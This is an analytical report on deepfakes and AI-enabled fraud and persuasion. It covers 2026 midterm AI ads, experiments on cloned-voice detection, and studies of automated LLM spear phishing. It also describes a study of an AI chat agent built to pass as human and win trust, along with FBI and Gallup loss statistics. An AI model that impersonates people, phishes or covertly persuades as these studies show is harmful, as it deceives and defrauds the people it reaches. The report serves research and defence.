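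Paxton and other critics had often left out the lock when they quoted this remark. AI turned this familiar distortion into a more memorable scene. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, told Tuquero that such scenes used to require "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble. This is a fair reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that most fakes of 2024 would have cost a few hundred dollars without AI. But a sponsor that can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on airtime could also have hired a lookalike and a singer, so for such sponsors AI's main advantages are speed and the use of the opponent's actual face.

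The Bulwark described an awkward choice for Talarico's campaign, because condemning the ad or threatening to sue would draw more attention to it. A candidate can't recall an ad the way Moratti's bank could freeze a transfer, and correcting the ad may help spread it.

### Did the ads sway voters?

Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a post-election report for NPR, Javaid (2026) describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses across the country. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. The strategists had an interest in that explanation, since it suggests that future ads will work better.

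The results show that AI advertising was not powerful enough to rescue the party that used it most, but, as with Biden's win in New Hampshire, they don't rule out a smaller effect. In a state where some eight million people vote in a midterm, deepfakes that cut Talarico's lead from four percentage points to three (hypothetical margins) would have reduced it by about 80,000 votes. The ads could also have helped him by annoying people. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

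If Talarico's victory showed that deepfakes don't work, it would also show that the mostly conventional advertising against him doesn't work. In the two weeks to 11 October, only 27% of ad spending in the Texas race favoured him, which leaves about $70 million on the other side. A more cautious reading is that other things mattered more, including a bad year for Republicans nationally and a weak opponent. An El País story from late September, which Dale Leal links to, reported that more Republicans were calling Paxton's nomination a mistake and expected to lose the seat.

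Results in other races were mixed. Cornyn, shown dancing in Paxton's video, lost his primary. Ed Gallrein won his challenge to Thomas Massie in a Republican primary for a House seat in Kentucky, but deepfake ads had attacked both men, so a deepfaked candidate was almost certain to win.

Comparing many races would not solve the problem either, because sponsors choose their targets. They have little reason to spend money attacking someone who is going to lose anyway. If they mostly target strong candidates, deepfaked candidates will tend to do well even if every ad loses them votes.

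A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Streaming services can show different ads to different households, so a researcher could randomly assign households to see the AI ad, a conventional ad with the same message, or neither. After the election, the researcher would ask people in all three groups how they had voted. Comparing the AI-ad group with the group that saw neither ad would show the AI ad's effect, and comparing it with the conventional-ad group would show how much of that effect came from AI.

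Such a trial would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in a close race, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting half a point would take four times as many. Researchers could avoid the survey by randomly assigning whole neighbourhoods and using official vote counts, but they would need a campaign willing to withhold its ads from some of those neighbourhoods and then publish the outcome.

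Rogelberg reports that Ridout worries that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an ad as AI-made, and that some voters may stop believing anything. Walker describes similar concerns among other experts. These predictions are reasonable, but election results can't test them.

### Covert fakes and false voting instructions

The Wesleyan count is of little use for finding covert operations because it covers advertising on television, streaming services and websites, where the buyer usually has to give a name. It would not include a fake that a foreign agency posts from an anonymous account, or a consultant's robocall that gives voters the wrong polling date.

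Warnings about such fakes continued in 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), published a month before the vote, recalled that experts had expected fabricated evidence of fraud in 2024 and that American intelligence officials had described foreign operations experimenting with AI. This is evidence of concern and earlier attempts, but the well-documented deepfakes of the midterms have known domestic sponsors, and none told people to stay at home or vote on the wrong day. Covert fakes, such as a robocall like Kramer's, may still have gone unnoticed.

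### What changed after 2024

In 2024, many people who used AI to deceive voters hid their identities. Nearly half of IPIE's incidents had no known source, and Kramer spoofed his phone number. In 2026, Paxton's campaign, the Republican Senate committee and Citizens for Sanity published deepfakes under their own names. The contrast is partly due to the data, because IPIE collected incidents of every kind and Wesleyan counts only ads. Even so, it is striking that a major party's official committee put invented footage of an opponent in an ad.

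Television viewers could usually learn who had paid for these ads, but nearly three-quarters of the ads had no disclaimer disclosing the use of AI.

Campaigns had recently avoided generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public, according to Tuquero's summary of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Promise and Peril* (2025). Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the centre, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since been "a really normalizing force". Greenwood also cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI in their work at least weekly, up from 59% a year earlier.

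Daepp and colleagues argued that law and reputation had restrained political deepfakes in 2024. The midterms suggest that reputation is a weak restraint once a party's leaders use AI images themselves. Voters' disapproval did little to stop the ads, perhaps because some voters who dislike deepfakes dislike the other party more.

Future ads may also be harder for outsiders to see. Javaid (2026) reported in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data that AI companies gathered during this cycle will help campaigns aim ads at very specific audiences. The Genesis video was public, so Talarico could answer it and reporters could check it. If a campaign shows each small group of voters a different fake, the person depicted may never find out what those voters saw.

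## What experiments show about deception and persuasion

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of a fake, whereas nobody can observe how the Texas Senate race would have gone without the Talarico deepfakes, or the Fideuram fraud without the cloned voice. Researchers can't steal people's savings or tamper with a real election, so each experiment tests one step between a fake and the harm it might do. Most of the experiments so far also used AI tools from early 2025 or earlier, which are weaker than those fraudsters and campaigns can use now.

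### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, the service behind the fake Biden robocall. In one test, 304 people heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some clips were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median participant judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices.

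Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. That may help less against voice conversion, because the fraudster speaks live and supplies the natural pauses and hesitations.

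Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got a worse result for listeners. They ran three tests in October 2024, each with 50 people in Britain, using ElevenLabs clones made from about four minutes of speech. In one test, listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings human. To separate skill from a general habit of answering "human", Lavan and colleagues calculated a score called d′:

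d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that listeners can't tell the two apart. Theirs was 0.10, too close to zero to count as evidence of any ability. Listeners who compared real people with voices that AI had invented, rather than copied, scored 1.30.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or cloned. This probably made the task harder, since many of Barrington's participants said they listened for breathing.

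None of the listeners in either study knew the speakers. A mother who hears her daughter, or a banker who hears a lawyer he knows, can compare the voice with a much better memory. But the participants were concentrating on the voices, and nobody was frightening them. The results make it more plausible that the Brightwell and DeStefano calls used cloned voices, but this remains unproven.

### AI-written phishing

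Many of these frauds began with a written message, and the response to one is fairly easy to measure by counting who clicks on a link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a chosen person. GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of the target, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write an email. The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. The participants expected marketing emails.

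Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 email addresses as part of a university's security training. The university had announced that fake phishing emails were coming, but not exactly when. The researchers used small models on their own hardware, as a criminal might do to avoid leaving traces with an AI company. For comparison, a phishing researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

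| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The tie between AI and experts in the 2024 test is less impressive than it looks, because the experts wrote one email about a research project for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The groups were also small, with only about 25 people each, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

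In the 2026 test, the expert beat the AI by more than two to one, probably in part because the models were small. The AI emails still got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, but this exaggerates the benefit of personalisation because the generic emails also went to people about whom the web search had found nothing, and those people seldom clicked. Among people with some public information, generic emails had click rates of between 3.3% and 7.6%.

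The pretext can matter as much as personalisation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a field experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which a threat about course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all emails tested. Comparing click rates between studies therefore shows little about the AI models.

The evidence on time and money is stronger. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while their tool did it for roughly four cents. Czybik and colleagues spent less than three cents per email. At the click rates they measured, the AI cost about 30 cents per click, while the expert worked for almost half an hour per click. These results match the 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that AI would weaken the trade-off between the quality and quantity of attacks.

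Students and university staff aren't typical fraud victims, so Heiding also worked with Reuters on a test of 108 older Americans. About 11% clicked on one of nine emails written by five chatbots, according to Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication that carried the Reuters report. Five of the nine emails drew clicks. The test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether older people would have clicked less on those.

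### A week with an AI companion

An investment scammer may have to keep up a friendship for months, while a phishing email has to work only once. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied whether AI could keep up such a friendship in romance-baiting, also called pig butchering. They interviewed 145 insiders from the scam industry, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into it. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, almost entirely by text.

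They then had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Software around the model split long replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, summarised each day's conversation so the agent could refer back to it, and took the agent offline at night.

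On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers installed it when the AI asked (46%), and four did when the human asked (18%). Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

The difference in compliance is only six people. Every volunteer was paired with both partners, so the statistical strength of the result depends on how many complied with both. If everyone who complied with the less successful partner also complied with the other, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.03, which researchers usually accept as significant. If nobody complied with both, the p-value is 0.18, which is usually not considered significant. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred one of the apps. Real scammers also have more practice than the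 university employees and much more at stake.

The experiment is better evidence that an AI agent can pass as human for a week. Some volunteers became suspicious, and one asked whether the partner was using AI, but nearly all who had doubts came to believe they were talking to a person. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the clues may also have been noticeable all along, and people may have needed a reason to look for them.

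These results don't show that AI can run the whole scam. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most strangers ignore a scammer's first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The insiders said scam companies give the final stage, when the victim invests, to experienced human staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

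### Does video deceive more than text?

Fears about political deepfakes rest partly on the idea that people believe what they see. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this by presenting the same invented scandal in different formats. In autumn 2020 they showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed with real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained a false story about Senator Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written item or a skit by an impersonator. Others included an ordinary attack ad or contained only the real news.

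The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from WashU, one of the researchers' universities. These differences are not statistically significant. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the other formats or the attack ad did.

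AI therefore added almost nothing to people's belief in the false story. The experiment could not show whether AI helps a falsehood spread, because the researchers put the story in the feed themselves. On a real platform, people might watch and share a video when they would have scrolled past a headline.

In a second task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% spotted the fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial remark about tax, while 89% spotted the one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Party loyalty affected how people judged the genuine clips. Half of Republicans but a fifth of Democrats believed a real recording that embarrassed Barack Obama.

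The clips differed in technical quality and subject, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that demand limits the spread of political falsehoods. It also suggests that propagandists face a trade-off, because the claims that would do the most damage are often the hardest to believe.

### Warnings and false denials

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that telling people a video is fake only partly cancels its effect. In the most complete of their three experiments, registered in April 2023, 275 Americans watched a deepfake that the researchers had made with face-swapping software. In it, a fictional official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely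 guilty).

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A real video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that this video was fake | 0.62 |
| The deepfake, after a general reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| The deepfake, with no warning | 2.14 |

The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. Across the experiments, the video influenced even people who said they believed the warning.

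The official was fictional, so these participants knew little about him beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the way they framed the task may explain some of the video's remaining influence. Voters who already know a candidate might rely less on a video they know to be fake.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), used newer software and got a similar result. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read an account of a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated witness blame a local politician. A warning that the video was probably fake considerably reduced belief in his guilt, but people who received it still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did. Some remaining suspicion is reasonable, because the warning said only that the accusation was "likely to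 be false".

Warnings can also make people doubt genuine evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a real video of an actor making the same confession. The average guilt rating was 2.18 with no warning and 1.49 after the general reminder that deepfakes exist.

Politicians could exploit this doubt, an advantage Chesney and Citron described as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a political scandal from text or video, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another the politician blamed opponents and appealed to loyal supporters. Others saw a plain denial, an apology or no response, according to EGAP's *How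 politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*.

Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that falsely calling a scandal story misinformation cut opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%, when the scandal was reported in text. These false claims made no significant difference when the scandal was shown on video. A fact-check could also erase the politician's gain.

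These experiments found a liar's dividend, but not for video, the medium that prompted the theory. That may be changing, since the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. Schiff and colleagues expect false claims of deepfakery to become more effective as people learn what the technology can do.

### Persuasion without a fake person

AI can also change political opinions without imitating anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a chatbot that had moved opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale would move them by about 9 after a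 51% improvement.

Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive chatbots worked mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Tailoring political messages has a weak effect, which is at odds with old fears about personalised propaganda and with the phishing results. This is probably because personal details in a phishing email make the sender seem genuine, whereas mentioning the reader's job doesn't make a political argument much stronger.

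In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates rather than issues. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish campaigns, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

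By 2026, researchers were comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The conversations were in writing, so the debaters couldn't use their voice or presence, and AI could produce facts faster than anyone can type.

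In experiments, a chatbot talks to one willing person at a time. Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that a single operator could soon run thousands of AI personas that keep consistent identities, join online communities and adapt to replies, giving the impression that many independent people share a view. Their warning is a forecast rather than an experimental result. Software can already sustain one such persona for a week, as Gressel's agent did, but nobody in that study was trying to change political views, and the volunteers had agreed to chat.

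### What would change with more capable AI

Listeners in studies like Lavan's were already close to guessing, so better cloning software can't make them much worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. Better software is more likely to matter in live conversation, where a clone has to react to interruptions and show believable emotion.

AI has more room to improve in phishing. The human expert in Czybik's study wrote from the same kind of public information as the small models and got more than twice as many clicks. The models also did worse with the people they had the most information about, who clicked only about half as often as others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given detailed profiles, a weakness a stronger model might not share.

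More realistic video may change political belief less than better chatbots will. Written text deceived as many people as the Warren deepfake did. That experiment is worth repeating because video generators have improved so much since 2020, but better software can't by itself make an implausible scandal plausible. Chatbot persuasion could improve faster, and campaigns would not have to wait for larger models, because most of the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from training and instructions.

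### From a click to a loss, and from an opinion to a vote

A click alone does the victim no harm. In a typical phishing attack, the victim must also enter a password, the attacker must get past any second login check, and the account must hold something worth stealing. Suppose one person in ten who clicks gives up a password, and one password in ten leads to a theft (both rates are invented). At Czybik's click rate, 1,000 emails would produce 100 clicks and one theft. The emails would cost about $30, so the attack could still be very profitable.

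A persuasive conversation also may not change how someone votes. A shift of 3.9 points on a 100-point scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of people switched sides, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. Researchers also usually measure opinions soon after the conversation, while real voters have days or weeks to forget it and hear the other side. The campaign experiments that Simon and Altay cite found no average effect on vote choice.

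Participation is the largest difference. Researchers recruit people to talk to a political chatbot, but a campaign has to find voters who will do so voluntarily. If one voter in 20 agreed and one in 50 of those switched sides (again, invented rates), the chatbot would change one vote in 1,000. That matches the theft rate in the phishing example, but it would move the margin by only 0.2 percentage points.

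An outsider with a persuasive model still has to find an audience, but popular general-purpose chatbots already have one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots every week, and that some ask about politics. A company that slanted its own chatbot would reach those users without needing to fake anybody's face or voice.

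## What the loss figures and incident counts measure

Experiments can show that a fake works, but not how much harm fakes have done. To estimate that harm, people usually use the money victims report losing or the number of incidents that journalists and researchers record. Both are indirect measures that depend heavily on who notices the use of AI and who reports it.

### The FBI's first AI figures

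The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints about online crime from individuals and businesses. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first edition with a section on AI, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were tagged "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of total losses).

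| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged losses | All losses of this type | AI-tagged share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
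| Employment | 691 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $3 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for about 71% of the AI-tagged losses. Some of these scams used fake celebrity videos, while others used AI only to write messages. The FBI doesn't separate the two, so the $632 million is not a figure for deepfakes alone.

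Distress scams, such as the call to Sharon Brightwell, belong to the romance category. The FBI puts losses from them at just over $5 million but does not make clear whether this covers all distress scams or only those with a suspected voice clone. Either way, the total is far smaller than the investment losses, although cloned voices of relatives feature prominently in warnings about AI fraud.

The AI-tagged figures for the 26 crime types also add up to less than the AI-tagged total. They cover 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million with no crime type. The figures for all cybercrime have a similar gap, so some complaints probably never got a crime type. Investment fraud makes up 79% of the AI-tagged losses that have one.

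The business email compromise figure is the most relevant to cases like Arup, but it comes from only 135 complaints, so a single large fraud could change it greatly. About €95 million left Fideuram in February 2026, more than three times the American total for 2025 even at one dollar to the euro. The €36 million to €40 million that the bank did not recover would also exceed that total. If an American company suffers a €95 million fraud next year, the total could quadruple even if such frauds become no more common.

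### How a complaint gets the AI tag

The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It doesn't require a recording, a technical analysis or any other proof that the criminals used AI.

The tag therefore misses AI that victims did not notice or mention. An employee who pays a false invoice cannot know whether a chatbot wrote the covering email. Someone who spends months chatting with a scammer may never learn that software translated the messages. These omissions could largely explain why the figure for business email compromise is only 1%, but so could criminals' continued success with ordinary methods.

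The tag can also include frauds that did not use AI. A distressed parent may have heard an actress and mistaken her voice for a clone. A complaint that only repeated the Scam Empire call centres' claim to trade with AI would also get the tag. This error could be especially common among investment scams, which account for most of the money lost.

The FBI contrasts the $632 million with total investment losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't show it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

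SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a cybersecurity news article, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is probably a minimum for losses in cases where people suspected AI, since many victims never contact the FBI. But some cases may be wrongly tagged as involving AI, and some victims would have lost the money anyway, so it isn't a minimum for the losses that AI caused.

The figures can't show a trend yet either. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers prepared for political deepfakes while the actual harm came from fraud and sexual images. As evidence, Raza describes a more than tenfold rise in complaints to the FBI about synthetic media. But in its three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over, the FBI marks the AI tag as not captured in 2023 or 2024. A year-on-year comparison won't be possible until the 2026 figures are available, and by then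 publicity about AI may have made people more likely to mention it.

### What a survey adds

Surveys can reach people who never filed a complaint. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company questioned 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money. About 5.8% said this had happened to them personally in 2025, with an average loss of $4,371. Gallup multiplied these figures by the adult population:

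267.2 million × 5.8% × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

The true total is plausibly between $33 billion and $114 billion, because a few very large losses strongly affect the average. The victim lost $500 or less in 56% of the scams, according to Malek Ash's *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (2026).

Victims reported 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or federal law enforcement. They reported 3% of those that cost under $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Official statistics therefore capture a larger share of the money lost than of the scams, so dividing the FBI's figures by 0.13 would not correct them. The FBI also counts businesses' losses, which Gallup's estimate leaves out.

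Gallup also asked the 472 people who reported a scam in their household whether it had "included AI or a deepfake", and 12%, or about 57, said yes. Respondents relied on their own judgement, and Gallup acknowledges that victims may find AI hard to detect, so their answers are no better proof of AI use than the FBI's tags.

The share is still more than five times the FBI's 2.2% of complaints, probably in part because Gallup asked everyone the question, whereas a complaint to the FBI is tagged only if it mentions AI. The FBI's total also includes hacking and harassment, while Gallup asked only about scams.

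Gallup published no loss figure for AI scams. Estimating their cost to Americans as 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, would be right only if they cost as much on average as other scams. For example, 100 scams with Gallup's average household loss of $5,578 would total $557,800. If 12 of them involved AI and each of those 12 victims lost $500, AI scams would account for 1% of the money. If one of the 12 had instead lost $200,000, the share would be 37%.

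In the FBI's figures, too, losses are spread unevenly across types of complaint. Extortion makes up 8% of the AI-tagged complaints but only 0.3% of the AI-tagged losses. Investment scams make up 19% of the complaints and 71% of the losses.

### The forecast of $40 billion by 2027

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could push fraud losses in the United States to $40 billion by 2027, from about $12 billion in 2023. The $40 billion covers all fraud, not just fraud that uses AI. Deloitte's 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that people reported to the FBI that year, so the FBI's totals are a reasonable way to check the forecast.

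Those totals rose by about a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, and by 26% in 2025. Two more years of 26% growth would bring them to about $33 billion. Reaching $40 billion in that time would require about 38% a year, so the forecast looks somewhat high but not absurd.

If the forecast was for AI-tagged losses, it has no realistic chance of being right, because the $893 million would have to grow about 45-fold in two years. But by Gallup's central estimate, Americans had already lost far more than $40 billion in 2025 to scams that mostly did not involve AI, as far as the victims could tell.

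Even if the FBI's total reaches $40 billion, that won't show that AI caused the increase. Reported losses grew about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, before most criminals had access to good generative AI. That was faster than in either of the last two years. To attribute the later growth to AI, an analyst would need an estimate of what losses would have been without it, which could come from comparing types of fraud where AI is easy to use with types where it isn't.

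### Why disinformation has no comparable ledger

Political fakes leave no equivalent of a bank record. Voters who learn that a fake fooled them have nowhere to report a mistaken vote as a loss, and there is no accepted unit for measuring that loss. The damage may also extend to people who never saw the fake, because an election's result affects everyone.

The available figures can't show whether fraud or political deepfakes do more harm, because they measure different things. For example, the $187 million behind AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms is what advertisers spent, while the FBI's $893 million is what fraud victims lost, so the gap between them doesn't mean that fraud is almost five times as harmful. A closer match for the $187 million would be what scammers spend on advertising. Meta estimated that it earned $7 billion a year from high-risk scam ads, though not all of those scams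 used AI.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases appear to offer a common unit, since a fraud and a political fake can each be one entry. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm that gets recorded.

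Exposure means the opportunity for harm, such as the number of people scammers call with a cloned voice. If the number of calls doubles and journalists report twice the share of cases, the incident count quadruples even though each call is no more dangerous than before.

Incident counts also depend on how the incidents are collected. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions. It had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked, while the OECD's monitor, which uses software to sort news stories, had 9,218. Part of the difference is duplication, because the OECD's software can count articles about the same event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. A fraud like Fideuram, which produced new revelations for weeks, could be counted several times.

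Entries also vary greatly in scale. A simple count would give Brightwell's $15,000 case the same weight as Fideuram's €95 million case. In a test case on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each matching entry in the AI Incident Database described. The estimated total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described large groups instead of single events.

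*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for some of these problems in 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count surged in 2023, but adjusting for media attention and the availability of software moves the turning point back to March 2022. No regulator counts deepfakes, so neither date can be checked against an outside record.

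Mengesha and colleagues also concluded that they could not tell from the data whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to exposure, because attackers don't publish how many people they target and failed attacks usually go unreported. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using the number of people who might be targeted, which they considered a weak substitute for the number actually attacked.

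### Why opinion manipulation came first in 2024

One widely cited count seems to contradict the view that fraud is the larger problem. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, classified 191 cases of misuse, mostly from news reports between January 2023 and March 2024. The most common goal was to manipulate opinion (27%), followed by making a profit, for instance by selling AI-written books or sexual deepfakes (21%), and scams and fraud (18%).

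Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of cases, but their table counts 249 tactics, so a case involving three tactics counts three times. The two money-making goals, profit and fraud, together account for 96 tactics, compared with 66 for opinion manipulation, so the ranking also depends on whether they are separate categories.

Impersonation, the tactic closest to a deepfake or voice clone of a real person, appears 22 times in scams and 20 times in opinion manipulation. Opinion manipulation led overall largely because it also included invented online personas, fabricated scenes and altered pictures of public figures.

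News coverage probably affected the ranking as well. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that journalists favour sensational cases and that companies may keep attacks private. They count the $25 million fraud at Arup as only one of the 191 cases in their dataset.

Researchers have also focused on public figures. Raza sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection by keyword and found that 389 addressed a particular threat. Of those, 71% dealt with face-swap or talking-head video, mostly of public figures, and only one paper dealt mainly with sexual images of private individuals. The search covered few security conferences, which may have published some of the missing work, but that is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

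Figures on the neglected harms can also mislead. Raza cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that AI-generated child abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, about a 260-fold increase. The foundation's combined total for images and videos rose by only 14%. Both figures are correct, and the increase in videos matters, but the 260-fold rise is due as much to the small starting number as to the growth of the problem.

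### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would have to start with confirmed harm on both sides, meaning payments that investigators have traced to a fake and beliefs or votes that a fake changed. Comparing the FBI's loss figures with a list of political incidents doesn't do this, and neither does comparing victims' bank records with the lack of a proven election upset.

Money also can't be the only measure of harm, as Elijah Heacock's $50 payment shows. The FBI's 214 AI-tagged complaints about crimes against children in 2025 involved only $9,866 in combined losses. The number of victims and how badly they were harmed would be a better basis for comparing sexual images with fraud.

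The comparison should count only the losses that AI added. If AI increased losses in the FBI's tagged investment cases by 20% over what the same scammers would have stolen without it, then it caused about $105 million of the $632 million. If translation and scripting tools, which victims never notice, increased losses from all investment fraud by 5%, then AI caused about $412 million of the $8.65 billion. Both percentages are invented, and no published data show which is closer to the truth.

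Rare but severe outcomes are the hardest to account for. Most political deepfakes may have almost no effect, but one that decided a national election could matter more than years of fraud. Averages from ordinary cases are of little use in judging such an event, just as 135 American complaints contained no indication of a loss as large as Fideuram's.

The record sets a rough upper limit on the chance that a deepfake decides a national election. If something has not happened in *n* comparable trials, statisticians can usually rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about 3/*n*. If 60 national elections took place in 2024 and no deepfake decided any of them, the chance per election could still have been as high as 5%. Even that limit assumes that someone would have recognised a decisive fake, which is doubtful in a very close race. Ruling out a chance above 1% would take about 300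 elections, and the software would have changed many times before researchers had observed that many.

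## Which safeguards fit which cases

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm deepfakes cause, but many individual cases are documented in enough detail to show where the attack could have failed. An attacker has to make the fake, deliver it, get someone to believe it, and get that person to act, usually by paying or changing a vote. Afterward, the attacker still has to keep the money, and a harmful image may keep circulating. A safeguard helps if it interrupts any of these steps.

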